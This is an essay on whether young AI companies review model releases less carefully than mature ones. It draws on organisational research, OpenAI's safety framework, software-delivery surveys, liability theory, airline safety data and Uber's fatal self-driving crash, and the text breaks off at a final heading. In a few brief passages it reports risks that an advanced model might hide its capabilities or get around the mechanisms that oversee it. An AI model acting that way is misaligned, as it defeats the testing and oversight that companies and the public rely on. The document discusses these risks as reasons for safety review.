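# Institutional checks, speed and safety review in young and mature AI companies

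## How organisations acquire checks, and the argument about young AI companies

An institutional check is a standing rule, role or body that can delay, change or stop a proposed decision. Examples include a bank's credit committee and a rule that two people must sign before money leaves an account. Companies tend to have few checks when they start and more as they age. Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are still young, and they release powerful new models every few months.

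A familiar argument links these facts. It has five premises:

1. Mistakes lead organisations to add checks.
2. Organisations seldom remove a check once they have added it.
3. Older organisations therefore take longer to decide.
4. Young AI developers have few such checks.
5. They therefore deploy their models sooner and with less review.

A company deploys a model when it releases it to the public (external deployment) or puts it to use inside the company (internal deployment). "Review" here means safety review, which consists of the tests, the written assessment and the company's decision on whether a model is safe enough to use or release.

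Some people who accept the argument see having few checks as an advantage, because a company that can act quickly can also correct itself quickly. They have in mind reversible decisions, which a company can easily undo, such as running a limited test that it can switch off. Others see having few checks as a danger, because the worst accidents would cause external harm, meaning damage to people other than the company and its customers, and those people had no say in the release. Still others doubt the argument itself, because a new company might design better checks than it would have inherited, or competition might set the pace of release regardless of a company's age.

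Later sections test the premises against what the companies have done. Research on the second and third premises began before any of these companies existed, and it supports them only in part.

### Why age should slow an organisation

The starting point for this subject is the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 argument that new organisations fail more often than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. The staff of a new organisation have to learn roles that nobody has held before, and they have to do so among strangers. Outsiders have little reason yet to trust the organisation, and its established rivals already know their business. It also lacks the settled way of working that an older organisation can fall back on. Stinchcombe's argument does not concern speed.

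In 1984, Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of why organisations are slow to change. They argued that customers, investors and courts favour organisations that produce consistent results and can account for how they produced them. To do both, an organisation has to keep the same roles, procedures and lines of authority from day to day, which makes it hard to change on purpose. The organisations that survive therefore tend to be the rigid ones, and they become more rigid with age because practice makes them better at repeating what they do. Hannan and Freeman called this rigidity structural inertia.

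This falls some way short of the third premise, because structural inertia is slowness in changing the organisation itself: its goals, form of authority, core technology and market. A company that has always approved products in an afternoon could be very inert in this sense and still approve them that quickly. In Hannan and Freeman's account, reliability brings this slowness with it, so the slowness is not purely a loss.

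What usually slows a single decision is the approval layer, one sign-off by a person or group outside the team that did the work. Each layer takes time, and according to the first premise most layers began as a response to something going wrong. The history of dangerous industries fits this well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI companies can do the same, for four reasons:

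- Some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, so there may be no second attempt.
- Capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, before adequate safeguards exist.
- An advanced model might conceal what it can do, or get around the restrictions on it.
- The expected rewards of AI push companies to put speed ahead of safety.

If they are right, a young AI company cannot wait for its checks to arrive in the usual way.

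### What Schulz found at Stanford

Martin Schulz, an organisations researcher, tested the second premise directly in *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998), which examined whether having many rules leads an organisation to write still more. He studied Stanford University's written rules much as an ecologist would study a population of animals, counting each new rule as a birth and measuring how the birth rate changed as the number of rules grew.

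Schulz found that the university produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules rose. The more radical theories of bureaucracy predict the opposite. They hold that every rule has gaps and exceptions, that people argue over them, and that administrators settle the argument with another rule. Schulz attributed the slowdown to organisational learning. When a professor asks for a sabbatical at a university with no policy on them, administrators have to think about the request, and they may write down their answer as a rule. The next request goes to a clerk, who applies the rule. As rules accumulate, staff meet fewer situations that seem new to them, so they have fewer occasions to write a rule.

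Schulz found that the number of rules written each year falls as the number in force rises. The total still grows in any year when more rules are written than dropped. Suppose a university writes twelve rules a year and drops two, and a generation later writes five and drops two. Its yearly net increase has fallen from ten rules to three, but the total is still growing.

Stanford did keep adding rules. March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, coded the university's rules on student conduct, faculty appointments and tenure, faculty governance, accounting and purchasing from its founding in 1891 to 1987. Vakkuri (2002), in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of the book, reports that new rules outnumbered those that disappeared, though the total did not grow exponentially. So the second premise holds in a modest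 form. Rules do accumulate, but not at an ever-increasing rate, at least at Stanford.

The same record broadens the first premise, because many of the problems that led Stanford's administrators to write new rules were not mistakes. Vakkuri's account includes falling public funding, more outside regulation, rising student numbers, and new departments and programmes. The people who had made a set of rules went on thinking it sensible, and they made fewer additions and revisions than newcomers did after a change of regime. One such change came in 1961, when Stanford created an administrative guide. An organisation may therefore acquire its rules in bursts.

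It is unclear how far these findings apply to a technology company. Stanford's rules are a loose stand-in for checks because only some of them can stop a decision. A purchasing rule that requires a second signature can do so, unlike a rule that sets the dates of the accounting year. The study also covers only written rules, and Vakkuri thinks unwritten rules have considerably more influence on what people do.

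Some evidence comes from business. Beck and Schulz (2000), in *Comparing Rule Histories in the U.S. and in Germany*, compared the American university data with data from a German bank and found that the two organisations revised and suspended their rules in similar patterns. They took this as a sign that general principles apply. Freyland and Kieser (2001), in *The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning*, tracked every change to a German bank's personnel rules from 1970 to 1989. The rules became more stable as the bank gained experience with them. Freyland and Kieser had expected the volume of rules to stop the bank from learning, but it did not seem to.

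The build-up of rules looks worse in governments. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, 2023) describes a consistent rise in the number of policies, laws and rules that democratic governments adopt. But a government is a poor model for a company, which can drop a rule without passing a law.

The third premise is the weakest of the three because none of these studies measured how long decisions took. Schulz's explanation also partly contradicts it. Rules let staff handle familiar cases without deliberating, so having many rules should make routine decisions faster. It would slow unfamiliar decisions, where old rules apply badly but people still have to satisfy them. Releasing a new and more capable AI model is closer to an unfamiliar case than to a routine one, so the premise has some support for the decisions that matter here, though only by inference.

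### Age, size, wealth and culture

Here, "young" and "mature" refer only to the years since a company's founding. Microsoft was founded in 1975, Google in 1998, Meta (as Facebook) in 2004, DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. DeepMind does not fit neatly into either group, because it has been part of Google, an older company, since Google bought it in 2014.

Older organisations are usually larger, so the effects of age and size are easy to confuse. Singh (1990), a survey of research on how organisations begin and end, distinguishes the liability of newness from a liability of smallness. In the Stanford study, the university grew from 500 students to more than 12,000, but this growth had no direct link with the number of its rules. The researchers suspected that earlier work had mistaken the effect of an organisation's history for the effect of its size. Other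 studies do link growth to more rules, so the question remains open. The distinction between age and size matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are young but not small.

Young AI companies also have money to spend on safety staff, computing time for tests and outside evaluators. A rich young company can afford a review that a struggling older one cannot.

Culture may matter more than any of these. Stinchcombe also argued in 1965 that an organisation is shaped by the period in which it is founded. According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's guide to his essay, these initial forms often persist despite efforts to change them. *Building the iron cage*, a later study summarised on AcaWiki, sorted founders by the kind of organisation they had in mind (engineering, star, commitment, bureaucracy or autocracy) and measured how heavily administered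 their companies became. The founder's model predicted this better than the current chief executive's.

If the finding holds for AI developers, a five-year-old company whose founders wanted committees could have more checks than a 28-year-old company whose founders disliked them. The fourth premise would then be true of only some young developers. Seven companies are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of size, wealth and culture, so the comparison has to be made case by case.

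### One model's path from training to release

The fifth premise is about review, and a company can place checks at several points in its review process. Most large developers now describe this process in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling and colleagues, who examined twelve frameworks, think a complete one describes how the company identifies risks and measures them against a stated limit, which safeguards it applies, and who decides and who verifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet Californian and European law, is detailed enough for a reader to follow a model through most of the review process.

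**Capability tests.** OpenAI may assess a model at any time, including during development, but it always runs a set of tests before a deployment that the framework covers. The tests look for risks of severe harms, which include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for each of three kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and loss of control over a model. It has set no tiers for a fourth kind, the harmful manipulation of people's behaviour, and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. In cyber offence, a model in the lowest tier gives roughly as much help as public sources. A model in the middle tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened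 critical systems with no human involved.

OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. If a model reaches those scores, staff weigh further evidence before deciding, such as the faults experts find when they attack the model. The company treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

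**Safeguards.** The company next chooses protections that suit the model's abilities and planned release. If the remaining risk, called residual risk, exceeds the acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures bring it down. This is a release gate, a point in development that a model may pass only if it meets stated conditions. How strict the gate is depends on what counts as "acceptable", which the industry defines vaguely. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate.

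Independent evaluators can take part at this stage, which is also before release. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek their input, for example to stress-test the safeguards of a model near a new tier. They supply evidence and opinions, but the framework gives them no veto.

At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that judgement. The framework does not name the person who makes the final decision. For more on how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. In most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, it was also unclear who held the final decision or a veto, and companies hedged important steps, such as a pause in development, with phrases like "as appropriate".

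A company may let its staff use a model whose risk falls within the limit before releasing it to the public. The framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around the mechanisms people use to oversee it. A check made only at the public launch would come too late to prevent harm that begins inside the company.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI publishes such details at launch, after the decision to release the model, so the card cannot delay that release. However, knowing that the details will be published may make the people who decide more careful.

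After release, OpenAI watches for misuse with automated detection, human reviewers and investigations, and it has a plan for handling safety incidents. It relies mainly on monitoring for some risks, and considers it better than tests before deployment at catching many forms of harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

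Monitoring works as a check only if the company can still act on what it finds. OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Other developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. They cannot recall those copies, so any check that could stop the model has to come before release.

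## The case that fewer approvals are an advantage

Some engineers think approvals take longer and catch fewer problems than companies expect. On this view, a young AI company can find a fault in its product and release a fix while an older rival is still waiting for approval. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a good deal of evidence supports it. It is less clear how well it applies to releasing AI models.

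### Most of the delay is waiting

In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, passes on a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. He starts with a simple bug fix:

- Writing the fix takes 30 minutes.
- With a review by the colleague at the next desk, it takes 300 minutes, or five hours.
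- If a team of architects has to approve a design document first, it takes 50 hours, about a working week.
- If another team has to find room for all this in its calendar, it takes 500 hours, or about a quarter of a year.

One more layer of approval would bring the total to two and a half years. Pennarun says executives face delays like that when they want to change a product's direction.

The rule describes elapsed time. A reviewer may need only ten minutes for the fix, which waits in a queue for the remaining hours. The factor of ten is not a measurement, since Pennarun heard the rule decades ago, knows of no theory behind it and offers no data.

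A queue for review can produce a delay of that size. In the standard model from queueing theory, requests reach a single reviewer at random and vary in how long they take to review. The average time from request to answer equals the average review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If the reviewer is busy half the time, an answer takes twice the average review time. It takes ten times the average review time if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and twenty times at 95%. If queueing causes the delay, a company could shorten it without giving up any check by hiring more reviewers, which OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to do.

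An extra step can save time. Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software, found that teams got more done when requests to other departments went through the team's own manager first. It says this is because other departments answer faster when a manager they trust has already checked the request.

Pennarun expects faster coding to make little difference, because an AI that writes the fix in 3 minutes saves only 27 minutes of a five-hour process, or 9%. He therefore thinks companies can only keep getting faster by having fewer reviews, and he expects small startups to benefit most. They have few layers because they have few people, whereas a big company that suddenly dropped its reviews would fall into chaos. This argument is about size more than age, and it may not apply to OpenAI for long. Willison (2025) notes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000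 people in little more than a year.

### Why a second inspection can add little

Pennarun's other argument, about quality, comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose ideas shaped Japanese car manufacturing. Suppose a factory makes 100 faulty parts and inspects every part twice. If each inspection catches 90% of the faults that reach it, the first leaves ten faulty parts and the second leaves one.

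The calculation assumes that neither team of inspectors relies on the other, but Pennarun thinks they will. The first team can relax because it expects the second to catch what it misses. The second team is reluctant to get the first into trouble, and it can tell itself that anything the first missed was easy to miss. Suppose the first inspection now catches 80% of the faults and the second catches half of the rest. The first leaves twenty faulty parts and the second leaves ten. The company has paid and waited for two inspections, but the result is no better than that of one careful inspection.

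The people who make the parts may also become careless because they expect the inspectors to find their mistakes. If they make 150 faulty parts instead of 100, the same two inspections let 15 through.

All this applies to reviewers who share responsibility for the same judgement. A security specialist who reads code after a colleague has checked that it works is looking for different faults. Similarly, a safety review that repeats a product team's own tests might add little, while outside experts who try to break the model's safeguards could add a lot.

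By Pennarun's account, Toyota got rid of its inspection stage and gave every worker a button to stop the production line. American carmakers installed the same buttons, but their workers never pressed them because they were afraid of losing their jobs. The button is an institutional check but not an approval layer, because anyone can stop the work but nobody has to give permission for it to continue. Pennarun's case against approval layers therefore depends on having other checks that people use.

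### Outside approval and failure rates

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim tested the value of outside approval in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. They asked software teams how their organisations approved changes to live systems, and compared the answers with how long a change took to reach users, how often the team released changes, how quickly it recovered from a failure, and what share of its changes failed.

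Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board were slower on the first three measures, and their changes failed just as often. The authors concluded that such approval "simply doesn't work to increase the stability of production systems", in a passage quoted on the blog of Kosli, a software vendor. They recommended review by a colleague on the same team, with automated tests to catch bad changes.

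DORA, the research group that grew out of these surveys and now belongs to Google Cloud, also found in 2019 that formal outside approval slowed teams down, and it found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA's explanation is that teams facing slow approval save up their changes and release them together. A large batch disturbs the live system more and has more ways to go wrong. If managers respond to the resulting failures by adding approvals, the batches get larger.

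These are correlations, and they could appear even if approval boards reduce failures. The first premise of the argument about age is that organisations add checks after mistakes, so teams with a history of failures would be more likely to have an approval board. If the board brought their failure rate down to the average, a survey would show no difference between them and other teams, and the board would appear to have had no effect.

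Some evidence contradicts what critics of accumulated checks would predict. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how financial firms change their technology and found that changes succeeded more often at firms with strong governance and risk management. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer also tended to have higher success rates.

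The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The regulator suggested that they worked more like flight controllers, keeping changes from interfering with each other. The same law firm reports that technology changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of the most severe ones.

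Much of the disagreement may be about which changes get heavy review. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no link with failure rates or system availability, while effective change management was strongly associated with better availability. DORA advises companies to identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. For most software changes, this means less review than many companies now do, but a new and more capable AI model would get the extra scrutiny.

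### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools let developers produce more changes, which queue for the same reviewers. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend checking generated code a "verification tax" and warns that testing and approval have to grow with the volume.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). It measured AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted it and how readily they turned to it. Among people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, those who had adopted AI more reported higher throughput (more changes, delivered faster) and also more instability (failed releases and unplanned repairs).

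In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. By 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

DORA found no sign that instability hurt products and staff less where people used AI more. It was testing whether the extra failures do little harm because a team that ships quickly also repairs quickly, as a defender of speed could argue.

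DORA's finding on speed and stability is more favourable to the case. It calls the trade-off between them a myth, because two of its seven groups of teams, each with 20% of respondents, did well on both. Another 17% of respondents worked on stable systems but had inefficient processes that wore them out and held back their results. Fast teams can therefore be stable, although a survey cannot show that a slow team would do as well if it dropped an approval. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, stress that without strong automated tests and fast feedback, a larger volume of changes leads to instability.

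*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where human review became lighter. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers and found that the company nearly met the target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automated reviews covered more of the code than human ones, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

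The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after release. This is good evidence that the company could manage with less human attention per change, at least over those months. It does not show that human review had been useless, because developers undo only the changes whose faults they notice, and the company had added automated review as human review decreased.

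Pennarun warns that companies cannot cut stages of review without replacing them, and gives the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fuel-tank fires, and Boeing's recent aircraft as examples of what happens when they do. Spotify's approach was consistent with this warning. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back as the number of code changes grew.

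*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of about 1,200 developers, gives little reason to think that replacing human reviewers with AI is enough. It found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. The queue persists elsewhere too. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) examined 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Failure rates had fallen since the start of the year, but most teams were still not delivering any faster.

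### Codex in seven weeks

The best-known inside account of speed at an AI developer comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer and co-founder of the data company Segment. He joined OpenAI in May 2024, left after about a year, and published his reflections in July 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*, he said the company had a strong bias for action and encouraged staff to act on their own good ideas. He recalled that small groups built three or four prototypes of a coding agent, usually without asking permission, before the company decided to launch one.

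That product was Codex, an AI agent that writes and edits software. A team of about seventeen took it from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. French-Owen had never seen an organisation of any size go from idea to launch so quickly. Gizmodo reports that he also said it was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. The code also suffered. Nobody enforced a company-wide style, and he called the central code repository "a bit of a dumping ground" where things often broke.

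French-Owen wrote that a large number of people at OpenAI worked on safety, and that outsiders underestimated this. Most of the work he saw concerned practical risks, including hate speech, political manipulation, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer people worked on more theoretical dangers, such as AI systems that seek power. He added that most of the safety work went unpublished and that OpenAI should publish more of it.

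This is one former employee's admiring account, and it gives little detail about which approvals Codex had to pass. The seven weeks also didn't include developing and testing a frontier model from scratch, because OpenAI adapted the model inside Codex from o3, which it had released a month earlier. The launch was fairly cautious. OpenAI offered Codex as a research preview and ran it on its own servers, so it could have switched Codex off if something had gone wrong. The agent also initially had no internet access while it worked.

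### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models early makes later ones safer. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful incremental iteration". He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans.

The reasoning is that a company cannot foresee in a laboratory everything people will do with a model. If it releases a limited version, it can find faults and misuse while they can do little damage, and correct them before it builds something more powerful. The public and governments also get used to the technology in small steps. Altman wanted progress to begin soon and then proceed slowly, because a slow transition "gives us more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". He thought an early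 start would help keep progress slow, since less unused computing power would be available to speed it up.

OpenAI reasoned differently in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse and released successively larger versions over about nine months. In 2025 it explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which would have justified unusual caution with weak systems. By then it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and had concluded that the way to make the next one safe was "to learn from the current system".

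DORA's finding about batches partly supports this argument. If each release needed a year of approvals, a company would put a year of improvements into it, and users would get them all at once. OpenAI's reliance on monitoring to catch harmful manipulation is based on the same idea, that some problems appear only in use.

But gradual release is an argument for small steps, not for shorter or less careful tests before each one. The steps may also be larger than they look, since a model's abilities can improve unpredictably between versions. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company which waits to observe a model's effects will respond too late. That is a serious problem if the first bad effect is large.

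### Decisions that a company cannot undo

In a letter to shareholders published in 2016, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, distinguished between decisions a company cannot reverse, which he called one-way doors, and those it can, which he called two-way doors. He argued that companies should make irreversible decisions slowly and consult widely, but that most decisions are reversible and a small group with good judgement should make them quickly. Bezos thought that growing organisations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them slow and unwilling to experiment.

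Suppose a review delays a launch at a cost of $10 million and lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. The review is worth doing only if the failure would cost more than $1 billion. If the company could switch off the faulty product after two days, with losses of $1 million a day, the review would save an expected $20,000, so skipping it would be sensible. But if the failure could do $5 billion of irreversible damage, the same review would save an expected $50 million, five times what it costs. The calculation assumes that the company counts everyone's losses, including those of people who never used the product.

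Many of an AI developer's decisions are easy to reverse. The developer can change the instructions it gives a model, or offer a new feature to a few thousand users for a week, and reverse either decision the same day. For decisions like these, the evidence from software companies is a good guide, and a long chain of approvals probably does more harm than good.

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. It can still learn as it goes by publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but each of those releases is final. Some consequences are also irreversible when a company keeps the model on its own servers. If the model helps someone design a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing it does not take away the design or undo the break-in.

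The software research provides little evidence about such cases. Its measures count failures that teams notice and repair, which happen often enough to show up in a survey. An approval that prevented one disaster in every 10,000 releases would slow every team that used it and leave the ordinary failure rate almost unchanged, so it would look like a waste of time.

A company that wants to make reversible decisions quickly has to recognise the irreversible ones in advance. The people proposing a release have an interest in calling it reversible, and they may sincerely believe it is. Someone outside the team may therefore need to check that judgement, even at a company that has removed most of its other approvals.

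## The case that missing checks put other people at risk

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *How Large Companies Can Move Fast in AI* that startups are fast partly because they have little to lose. A large company has customers, revenue and a reputation, and a careless feature could damage all three or attract regulators. Even a three-person team there must therefore go through privacy, marketing, financial and legal reviews before it ships anything, which makes it slower than a startup of the same size. A startup with no customers or revenue may well go out of business anyway, so Ng thinks speed is the better choice for it.

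This is a sensible account of a company's own interests, but it includes only the company's losses. If a product leaks a patient's medical records, the patient suffers just as much whether the company has three employees or 30,000.

Ng's advice to large companies has the same gap. He suggests a "sandbox", a set of rules under which small teams can experiment without asking permission. Some of the rules would protect outsiders too, such as testing only on employees and keeping sensitive data away from the product. Another lets a team launch its product under a new brand with no direct tie to the company, which protects the company's reputation but not the customer.

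Ng is writing about prototypes of ordinary products, which rarely do much harm. Critics of fast-moving AI developers worry about a company applying the same reasoning to a product that could do more damage than the company could pay for.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the damages that a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the threat of damages gives such a party too little reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

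Suppose delaying a product for more safety work would cost a company $20 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worth it for society as a whole.

A company with $100 million in assets can lose at most $100 million, so halving the risk reduces its expected loss by only $0.5 million. That is less than the $20 million cost of the delay, so it ships. A company that could pay the full $10 billion would reduce its expected loss by $50 million, so it waits. The break-even point is $4 billion in assets, where cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves the same $20 million that the delay costs.

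Shavell put this in general terms. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. When *y* is smaller than *L*, a company that is indifferent to risk and has to pay for any accident it causes minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and if *y* is small enough it spends nothing.

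The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If a court would consider it careless to skip the delay, waiting removes the company's whole 1% risk of having to pay, instead of only half of it as before. The company now waits if it has more than $2 billion, so the one with $100 million still ships.

Shavell also thought that judgment-proof companies would take on too many dangerous projects. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

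The model leaves out other reasons to be careful. Founders may care about strangers or their own reputations, and a company's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets if it fails. Still, Shavell argues that the law gives a poor company less reason to be careful than a rich one, whatever the people in charge are like.

### Small firms in dangerous work

If small firms have less to fear from the courts, dangerous work might move to them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in jobs that expose workers to substances that cause disease many years later. A large firm can hand such jobs to a small separate one, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill and sues. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed how many small firms entered different parts of the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability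 rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which these firms entered risky industries.

That fits the theory but doesn't prove the motive. Stricter liability also changes an industry's costs and prices, which can allow new firms to enter even if they have no plan to avoid their debts.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared accidental pollution releases in American states with different liability laws. Making polluters strictly liable reduced the number and severity of releases, though the effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose if held liable, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

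These studies are about small firms, whatever their age. They support the idea that a firm with little to lose responds less to the threat of damages. Airlines offer better evidence about age itself.

### What happened at new airlines

Many new airlines started up after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, later compared airlines in their first five years with older ones. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) covers scheduled flights from 1990 to 1994 and gives these rates per 100,000 departures:

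| | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all airlines | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Accidents, large airlines | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Accidents, commuter airlines | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents, all airlines | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Enforcement actions, all airlines | 14.8 | 7.3 |

An accident here means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Incidents are lesser events, such as an engine malfunction.

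New airlines had a higher accident rate than established ones, but the difference rests on very few accidents. New airlines had 13 in five years, and at the established airlines' rate they would have had about eight. Almost the whole gap is among large airlines, where GAO's rates imply only four accidents at new companies. Among commuter airlines, which flew smaller planes, new companies were about as safe as established ones. GAO warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe, and more than half of them had no incidents.

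The incident figures are more reliable because new airlines had 176 incidents. New large airlines had about eight times as many enforcement actions per departure as established ones, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also inspected them about three times as often, and more frequent inspections will find more violations. Per inspection, new large airlines still had roughly two and a half times as many enforcement actions.

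The timing of the trouble is the most useful finding for thinking about AI companies. In their first year, new commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones, but by their third year their rate was twice as high. At new large airlines, the rate more than tripled between the first year and the second. GAO did not establish why, but FAA officials guessed that fleets had grown faster than the airlines' ability to train staff and maintain the planes.

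ValuJet fits that guess. It began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. Through 1994 its incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, yet the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as the others. In May 1996 one of its planes crashed, killing all 110 people on board. An FAA review that year recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years. GAO later reported that the FAA was using a national team to help review new carriers through their first year.

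If growth is the cause, the dangerous period for a young company comes after its first success, when it has many more customers and staff but the same few procedures. OpenAI's staff tripled in little more than a year. But the comparison with the new airlines in GAO's study is loose, because American airlines need federal approval of their manuals, aircraft and personnel before their first flight, while AI developers need no such licence.

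### Uber's self-driving unit

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The unit was about three years old and employed more than 1,000 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

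Uber forbade operators to use their phones in the car and had cameras that could show who was breaking the rule. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the operator on the night of the crash was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until about five months before the crash, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road while the other recorded what the system did. Uber then merged the two jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection, since a second person might have noticed the danger or reminded the first to look up. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

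The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's poor oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber had plenty of money and staff but still had no safety department, so those resources do not produce one by themselves. One crash cannot show that young organisations have more crashes. Herzberg was neither a customer nor an employee, and she had accepted none of the risk.

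Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, with two people in each car and a safety department independent of the development team. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. Uber told the NTSB that it expected a full safety management system, with procedures across the whole organisation for finding and controlling risks, to take four to five years.

### How speed creates its own deadlines

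A company might plan to move fast while it is small and add checks later. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) give a reason to doubt that this will be easy. They observed an internet startup for 19 months to see how an emphasis on speed affected its decisions, and found that a company's own past emphasis on speed can create the need for speed too, not only the market, as managers and researchers usually assume.

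Suppose a company skips two months of testing to launch early and then promises its customers a new version every quarter. It hires salespeople because of that promise and bases its budget on the sales they expect to make. By the third version, two months of testing would mean breaking contracts, so the company faces a real deadline that it created itself.

The speed-trap study examines one startup in detail, so it can suggest how the trap works but cannot show how common it is. Shepherd (2020) calls the wider evidence on fast decisions conflicting. Some research links them to better results in fast-changing markets, while other research finds that they harm new ventures. Shepherd cites the speed-trap study as a case where fast decisions led to bankruptcy.

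Most of that research also has Ng's limitation, because it evaluates speed by how well the company does. A company could profit from fast decisions for years while its mistakes harm other people.

### Why a company cannot improvise a stop

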